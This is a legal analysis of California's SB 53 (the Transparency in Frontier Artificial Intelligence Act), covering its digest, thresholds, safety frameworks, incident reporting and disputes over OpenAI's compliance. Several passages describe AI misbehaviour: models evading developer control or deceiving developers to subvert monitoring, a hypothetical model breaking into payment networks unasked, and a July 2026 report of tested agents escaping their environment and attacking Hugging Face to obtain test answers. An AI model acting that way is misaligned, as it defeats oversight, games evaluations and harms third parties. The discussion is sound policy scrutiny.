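# California's SB 53: the chaptered text and Legislative Counsel's Digest of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act

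## The document, its digest and its definitions

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the artificial intelligence models trained with the most computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build such models must publish certain safety documents and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who handle those dangers for raising concerns. The bill also starts the planning of a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its main part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act), is sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code. "SB 53" here means the whole bill, which also adds sections to the Government Code and the Labor Code.

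The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the Legislative Counsel's Digest, an official summary of about two pages, followed by the text of the law. The digest differs from the law in some respects, and only the law is binding.

### The chaptered text and the digest

After the governor signs a bill, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number, which becomes its citation, according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. SB 53 is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. The chaptered text is the final wording, including all amendments.

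The Legislative Counsel, whom the two houses appoint jointly and whose legal staff also drafts the bills, prepares the digest. It follows a fixed pattern, describing first what "existing law" provides and then what "this bill would" do. The word "would" remains from when legislators had yet to vote on the bill. The digest is not part of the law because it comes before the enacting clause, the line in which the people of California enact what follows.

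Courts start with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. They may turn to a bill's history, including its digest, only when the wording has more than one reasonable reading, according to the National Law Review's *California Courts and the Use of Legislative Intent Materials* (2019). A 2005 appeal ruling, *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering*, settled which documents count as history. Courts may use digests, committee analyses, earlier versions of the bill and predecessor bills, but not press releases or letters from the bill's author that the Legislature as a whole never saw.

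Whether a court considers a bill's digest can depend on whether the statute is clear. The digest of a 1978 bill stated that districts could not assign teachers to certain special posts without their consent. In a 1983 dispute, *California Teachers Assn. v. Governing Board of Central Union High School District*, the majority of the California Court of Appeal allowed a transfer without consent and held that where a law is clear the digest "must be disregarded". The dissenting justice accepted that rule but thought the statute far from clear, and would have decided for the teacher partly because of the digest. The opinion also calls it appropriate to examine the digest of an ambiguous statute, in a passage reprinted by Alexi, a legal research service.

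An omission from a digest can also count as evidence. In the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Lockyer v. Shamrock Foods Co.* (2000), a dairy company argued that a 1994 statute let it sell milk that met federal standards but not California's stricter ones. The court rejected the argument. It found the statute's wording unclear at first glance and went through the bill's history, noting, among much else, that four successive digests did not list the standards for whole, lowfat and skim milk among those the bill would repeal.

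The Legislature has expressly limited the digest's authority on one subject. *Government Code section 17575* requires the Legislative Counsel to state in the digest whether a bill mandates a new program or a higher level of service, but the commission that later decides the question need not follow that finding.

Where the text of SB 53 is clear, it prevails over the digest, which could matter only if the text is unclear. Under Section 5(b), judges must construe the bill liberally to carry out its purposes.

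### Origin

SB 53 followed a broader bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report dealt with transparency,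 incident reporting, independent evaluation and whom to cover. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and amendments in July brought it into line with the report. The same committee's July analysis of *SB 53* describes a version that required yearly outside audits from 2030. The September amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, stopped covering models below the computing threshold, and cut the penalties and the whistleblower coverage. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate 29 to 8 the next day; an earlier version had passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date.

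### The six sections

California organizes its permanent laws into codes by subject. Three of SB 53's six sections add to these codes, and the other three are not part of any code.

| Section of SB 53 | Place in the codes | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Sixteen findings on why the Legislature acted |
| 2 | Business and Professions Code, 22757.10 to 22757.16 | The Act: definitions, publication, reports to the state, penalties |
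| 3 | Government Code, 11546.8 | CalCompute |
| 4 | Labor Code, 1107 to 1107.2 | Whistleblower protections |
| 5 | None | General rules, including the relation to federal and local law |
| 6 | None | The reasons for keeping some reports from the public, which the state constitution requires the Legislature to give |

The findings in section 1 impose no duties, but they state purposes that are relevant to the liberal reading called for in section 5(b).

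### Where the digest and the law part ways

| Subject | Digest | Chaptered text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must "write, implement" and publish it | They must also "comply with" it: 22757.12(a) |
| Transparency report on each new model | No mention | 22757.12(c) |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | No mention | 22757.12(e) |
| Numerical thresholds | "As defined" | 22757.11 |
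| Incident reports | The state must set up a channel for them | Developers must use it, within 15 days, and must warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger: 22757.13(c) |
| Penalty | "A civil penalty for noncompliance" | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only: 22757.15 |
| Records closed to the public | Risk assessments from "internet use" | Risk assessments from "internal use": 22757.13(f) |
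| Review of the definitions | No mention | 22757.14 |
| Federal law | No mention | SB 53 yields to federal law that preempts it and to conflicting federal contracts: section 5(d) and (e) |

Most of these gaps are to be expected when sixteen pages are summarized in two, but a few would mislead someone who read only the digest. The most important is the omission of the words "comply with". A frontier AI framework is a developer's own documented protocol for managing catastrophic risks, and section 22757.15 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks it. Because the Act requires a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as "implement" it, a company can't argue that implementing the framework already counts as complying with it.

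The digest's line on penalties is misleading because it reads as though any developer could be fined for any breach. A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish a transparency report violates the Act, but section 22757.15 provides no penalty for that violation.

The Legislative Counsel's Digest of SB 53 mistakenly says "Internet use" where it should say "internal use", a phrase it uses correctly twice a few lines earlier. The error appears both in the copy that carries the Legislative Counsel's electronic attestation and in the copy in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site. It has no legal effect, because section 22757.13(f) clearly exempts from public records requests the assessments about models a company runs internally.

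### Which models and which companies

Section 22757.11 defines coverage in four steps, each narrower than the last. It begins with the **foundation model**, an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A chess program or a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not qualify, however much computing went into it.

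A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, such as individual additions or multiplications. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such processors would need just under four months.

The count does not stop at the first training run. It includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) and other material modifications. Take a developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

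8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

If two stages of a model's development each use less computing power than the Act's threshold but together exceed it, the finished product is a frontier model. If the Act didn't count the total, a developer could avoid it by dividing the work into stages.

A **frontier developer** is a person (including a company) who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The developer's intentions count, so if the developer in the example planned both stages from the start, the Act covered it from the first day of training, when training had used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

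These definitions fit together less well when one company builds on another's work. Suppose company A releases a model with downloadable weights after training it with 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The model's total includes the original run, so B's version, at 1.1 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer by how much computing "the person" has used or intends to use, and B has used only a fifth of the threshold. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody owes any duty for it. A court might find this ambiguous enough to consult the legislative history. The digest would not help, since it does not define a frontier developer. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one as having access to the level of computing that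 the threshold requires, which loosely suggests counting the developer's own resources.

A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and a parent company with $470 million is therefore large, because their combined revenue is $530 million. A minority investor's revenue does not count unless the investor has control, a word that the Act leaves undefined. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but has little revenue faces only the lighter requirements for frontier developers that are not large. A developer's status can change from year to year. A company that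 first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers must publish a framework and are subject to the civil penalty.

Newsom's veto message objected that SB 1047 could miss small, specialized models that are dangerous, and the objection still applies to SB 53's definitions. SB 1047 covered models above a 10^26 threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in finding (n) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. SB 53 does change the burden on developers above the threshold, who now mostly have to disclose what they do. This partly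 addresses the veto message's other concern, that SB 1047 would stifle innovation.

### Catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties concern **catastrophic risk**. Section 22757.11(c) defines the term by a series of conditions, and a danger must meet all of them to qualify.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, terms the Act does not define. It must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. Storage matters because a model stolen from a server can do harm. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be its only cause.

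The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Property can be tangible or intangible, but under section 22757.16 a fall in the value of equity does not count. If an AI system wrecks $300 million of a company's equipment and the company's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts.

The harm must all arise from a single incident. A model that contributed to ten separate accidents with ten deaths each would not meet the definition, although the total of 100 deaths is double the threshold.

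The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

Three exclusions follow. The first covers information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This reflects the working group's advice to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines and older technologies already allow. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is another chatbot built on a foundation model. It is less clear whether it applies when a model assembles scattered public facts into a usable recipe. The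 committee's analysis treats that kind of synthesis as what separates frontier models from search engines, so a developer could not safely rely on each fact being public. The other two exclusions cover risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A hypothetical case illustrates the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer finds in testing that its new frontier model, when left running unattended for days, breaks into payment networks that nobody asked it to touch. The developer plans to sell the model to banks as an unattended agent, and its security staff estimate that one break-in could destroy $1.4 billion worth of data and equipment. This is a catastrophic risk because the tests make the danger foreseeable, a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in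 damage, and the conduct is a cyberattack with no human oversight. The definition covers the risk itself, so it applies even if no break-in has happened. If the harm does occur, the Act classes it as a critical safety incident.

Suppose a criminal gang uses the same model to write ransomware. Gang members check every step and launch the attack themselves, and hospitals lose $3 billion. Read literally, the definition leaves this case out. The loss is large enough and there was a cyberattack, but humans supervised it throughout, no weapon of the listed kinds was involved, and the model did not escape its user's control. The state could reply that finding (j) names "malicious uses" and AI-enabled hacking among the Legislature's concerns, and that section 5(b) calls for a liberal reading, so "meaningful" oversight should mean oversight by someone trying to prevent harm. The text does not specify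 whose oversight it means. The literal reading seems stronger, since courts start from ordinary meaning, but the point is open to argument.

The definition also exists in two other versions. Section 1107 of the Labor Code repeats it for whistleblowers but uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", which makes it wider. The committee's September analysis gives the current wording near its start, but its comments use an older version in which the harm is damage to "rights in money or property". Courts may consult such analyses, which is a good reason to check any summary of SB 53 against the chaptered text.

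### The yearly review of the thresholds

Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm, and computing may stop being the best proxy for danger. The working group had urged policymakers to provide ways of updating thresholds and replacing the measures behind them. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. European regulators can also consider other signs, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold.

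SB 1047 would have created a board with power to change the law's scope by regulation, and earlier drafts of SB 53 gave that power to the Attorney General. The September amendments removed it, which the committee describes as a response to opposition concerns. Section 22757.14 only directs the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) and send recommendations to the Legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The section does not direct the department to review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

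The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes. Section 22757.14(b) also favors definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training begins whether the law will cover it. A test based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than a count of operations. It would fit these aims less well, however, because a developer can plan its computing in advance but cannot measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The department can only recommend changes, and the present thresholds stand until the Legislature passes another bill.

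## Safety frameworks and transparency reports

Section 22757.12 covers the two documents that the Act requires developers to publish. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model.

### The ten matters

A large frontier developer must post a framework on its website describing its approach to ten matters listed in section 22757.12(a). Anthropic outlined its plan for complying with the Act on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI (2026) announced its framework for the Act on 28 May 2026. The table compares the statutory list with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

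| | Matter the framework must address | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using national, international and industry standards | Draws on ISO 42001, a US government risk framework and a proposal from METR, an organization that tests AI models |
| 2 | Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none set out for harmful manipulation |
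| 3 | Applying safeguards based on those assessments | Safeguards fitted to the model's capability and the way OpenAI releases it |
| 4 | Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels"; a documented justification for accepting the rest |
| 5 | Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Outside evaluations and expert advice, alongside its own tests |
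| 6 | Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | A chapter on approving updates and assessing the framework |
| 7 | Securing unreleased model weights | Encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people, detailed logs |
| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A response plan covering detection, investigation and outside reporting |
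| 9 | Internal governance to ensure that all this happens | A chapter on who is responsible; recommendations from a Safety Advisory Group |
| 10 | Managing catastrophic risk from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight |

A capability threshold (item 2) is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer treats a model as more dangerous. In OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks, a model gives about as much help as public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model lets small organizations attack on a larger scale by automating work that used to limit them. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human help.

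Some thresholds are much harder to test. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control, Tier 3, describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. A test that found no evasion would prove little, because a Tier 3 model could also produce that result. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

Third-party assessment (item 5) means letting outsiders test the model or its safeguards, so that the company isn't the only judge of its own work. Anthropic says its outside testers have included METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the Act only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. Because the Legislature dropped compulsory audits from the bill, a developer could probably satisfy item 5 by writing that it seldom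 uses outside testers.

Model weights (item 7) are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Act refers to "internal or external parties", so a plan that covered outside hackers but not dishonest employees would be incomplete.

Item 10 exists because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statute covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI assesses internal models only for that one risk, and only in some cases, which on its face is narrower than item 10 requires.

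Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers mostly the same topics, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage by the AI or loss of control over it. The framework also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. A later description by Anthropic adds harmful manipulation to these risks.

### Describing an approach and keeping to it

The Act's legal force comes from requiring a company to "comply with" its own safety framework. The Act sets no safety standard itself. It doesn't specify which tests to run, what score is too dangerous, or when a company must hold a model back. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

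Suppose developer A writes in its safety framework that it will not release any model scoring above 20% on a test of weapons knowledge until an outside laboratory has checked the safeguards. Developer B writes that it will consider all the evidence and adopt the safeguards it finds appropriate. Both then release a model that scores 30%, with no outside check. A has broken the law, but B very likely hasn't, even though its model is no safer.

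A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days from the change to publish the new version and a justification, under section 22757.12(b). A company could therefore loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model under the looser rule on 3 June, and publish both documents at the end of the month. The Act doesn't define "material" or set any test for an adequate justification, so a company could presumably write that its competitors had already released similar models.

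Both companies also keep an older safety policy. Anthropic describes its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and the newer framework as its means of complying with SB 53. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and treats the newer document as the one that meets legal requirements. If the law applies only to the newer documents, a company can put its more demanding promises in the older policy and change them without notice or justification.

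Both older policies seem to fit section 22757.11(g)'s definition of a frontier AI framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess ...", whatever their owners call them. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. However, section 22757.12(a) refers to "a" framework that the developer publishes, which suggests that a company may choose which document counts.

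### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party. A developer does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, or for one it shares with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must include seven items:

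- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these items requires the developer to disclose anything about danger, and a smaller developer's whole report could fit on one page. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

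Under section 22757.12(c)(3), a developer can include the required information in a system card or model card instead of publishing a separate document. These cards describe a model's abilities and safety tests, and leading laboratories already publish them with new models. The Act encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures.

Developers largely decide for themselves how much they can change a model before they must publish a new transparency report. Item 6 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they determine that a model is "substantially modified". Smaller frontier developers are not required to have a framework, and the Act does not define the term.

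### False statements and redactions

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to documents the Act requires, so it should also cover interviews, blog posts and voluntary safety policies.

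The ban on materially false or misleading statements has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception should protect a company that reports, after careful testing, that its model can't help a novice build a weapon, even if a new prompting technique later shows that it can. It should not protect an executive who sincerely tells reporters, without checking, that outside experts approved the model.

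Section 22757.12(f) lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation. The section does not require an official to approve redactions beforehand or give readers a procedure for challenging them.

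### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under these rules came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

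OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. That report clarified that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had shown no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

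Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

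OpenAI owed nothing more if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. But if it narrowed the promise, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Either way, a company that discovers an ambiguity at release has an obvious interest in how it is resolved, and the Act has no rule that an unclear framework should be read against the company that wrote it.

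The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, but the laws cited on the complaint's first page are those on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

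The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time under the new framework. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. They noted that OpenAI had instead published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

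For cyberattacks, the omission may be mostly formal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates that model "Critical", and the company's definition of the rating closely resembles Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI did assign tiers, section 22757.12(c)(2) appears to require a summary of the results. If it didn't, it has to rely on the looser wording of its framework, which promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

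### Vague promises and "trust but verify"

These disputes support a basic objection to the Act, that a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise but can hardly break a vague one. OpenAI could be accused over GPT-5.3-Codex because its Preparedness Framework tied a particular rating to particular safeguards. The mitigations section of the document OpenAI wrote for the Act doesn't list which safeguards go with which tier. It commits the company to "appropriate" measures, and the decision that a model has reached a threshold rests on "a holistic judgment". Nothing shows that OpenAI chose this wording because of the February dispute, but it has obvious legal advantages for a developer.

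The case for the Act's design goes back to the governor's working group, which based the principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on an ethos of "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented the July amendments as building on that report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defense in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to check their claims.

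This is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into a statute in 2025. A fixed list of tests would have become outdated, and even a vague framework gives legislators something to compare with a company's conduct. Anthropic adds that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. That is true of the document a company publishes to comply with the Act, but less certain for its separate voluntary policy.

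However, the argument depends on checking, and the record of checking is weak so far. In both accusations, a nonprofit compared published documents without access to the tests themselves. The state has stronger powers, but the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

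Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still to be made. Their report is not a detached assessment, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The present law offers no easy remedy for vague frameworks, since section 22757.12 gives no agency the power to reject one for lacking detail.

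## Reports to the state on incidents and internal use

Section 22757.13 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large frontier developers must also regularly send OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

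### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

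A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured as a result. For catastrophic harm, the Act appears to require the full scale of a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a frontier model running unattended destroyed $400 million worth of a bank's data and hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report the loss, because the $1 billion figure is part of the definition of the risk. A less likely reading is that the risk materialized when the model attacked, so any harm would be enough.

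A theft of weights also goes unreported until someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no theft to report to OES unless an injury followed, perhaps months later. (The Labor Code's definition, which applies to whistleblowers, also counts property damage from stolen weights.)

A September 2025 amendment narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The committee's analysis doesn't name the categories, but the items on model weights and loss of control fit that description, since both require "death or bodily injury".

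The narrower duty spares developers from reporting every intrusion and OES from sorting through those reports. It also makes the reports that developers do file less useful. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the government and the public will already know about an event that causes deaths or massive damage.

### From discovery to the yearly report

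A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. The Act doesn't specify whether "discovering" means learning the facts or recognizing that they meet the definition. The difference could matter most for deception, since engineers may need weeks to tell from the logs whether a model hid what it was doing.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be OES. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves copied a model and seemed likely to kill people with it the next day, but had not yet hurt anyone, neither deadline in section 22757.13 would apply unless the model had also deceived its developer.

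The report itself is brief. OES's reporting channel must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer that learns more after filing its report may amend it but doesn't have to. Section 22757.13 gives OES no power to demand documents or question engineers. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how well the developer had secured its test environment, how long it took to notice the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

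OES must review reports from developers and may review those from members of the public, who can use the same channel. OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The recipients don't include companies that might be harmed next, and the section doesn't require a developer to warn a company whose systems its model has entered.

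The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain one by filing a request. Beginning on 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of large developers, OES may find it hard to describe a serious incident without revealing which developer was involved.

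According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, OES has set up a secure online portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center to accept incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director for homeland security, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that OES had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after a series of AI incidents that summer and had scheduled further meetings. More than seven months after the Act took effect, he said, OES was still writing procedures for responding to a serious report and bringing in the right agencies. The hearing is transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

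Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Snow answered that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and gave no number.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to OES in writing. The Act doesn't define "reasonable" or expressly let OES reject a schedule.

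These summaries could give the state warning before anyone is hurt, which incident reports mostly can't do. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their own most capable models first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. According to the committee, the September amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries.

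The phrase "any assessment" weakens the reporting duty, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The developer's framework must still cover internal use, but the developer largely decides which internal models to assess and how thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, companies have an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

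OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The provision on sharing reports with other bodies mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not the summaries, and the yearly report covers only incidents, so legislators may never learn what the summaries contain. Arnold and Llerena object to such limits in state laws. They argue that internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security, which the federal government is better equipped to handle.

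### Accepting a federal standard

Section 22757.13(h) lets OES accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules by adopting a regulation that designates a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document. The designated standard must have reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California, so a developer could comply by reporting only to the federal government.

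A developer that wants to use this route declares its intent to OES. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with section 22757.13, and failing to meet it violates the Act. Otherwise voluntary federal guidance would therefore bind a developer that opts in, until it revokes its declaration. The federal standard doesn't replace the internal-use summaries, which section 22757.12 requires separately. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

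Snow told the August hearing that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk, which left OES with no obvious standard to designate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent.

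No court has applied the Act's definition to these events, so any answer depends on interpreting the text. The items on stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and the attack caused none that is known. The known financial damage was far below the $1 billion that the item on catastrophic harm seems to require. The only remaining item is deception of the developer, and each of its elements is open to argument.

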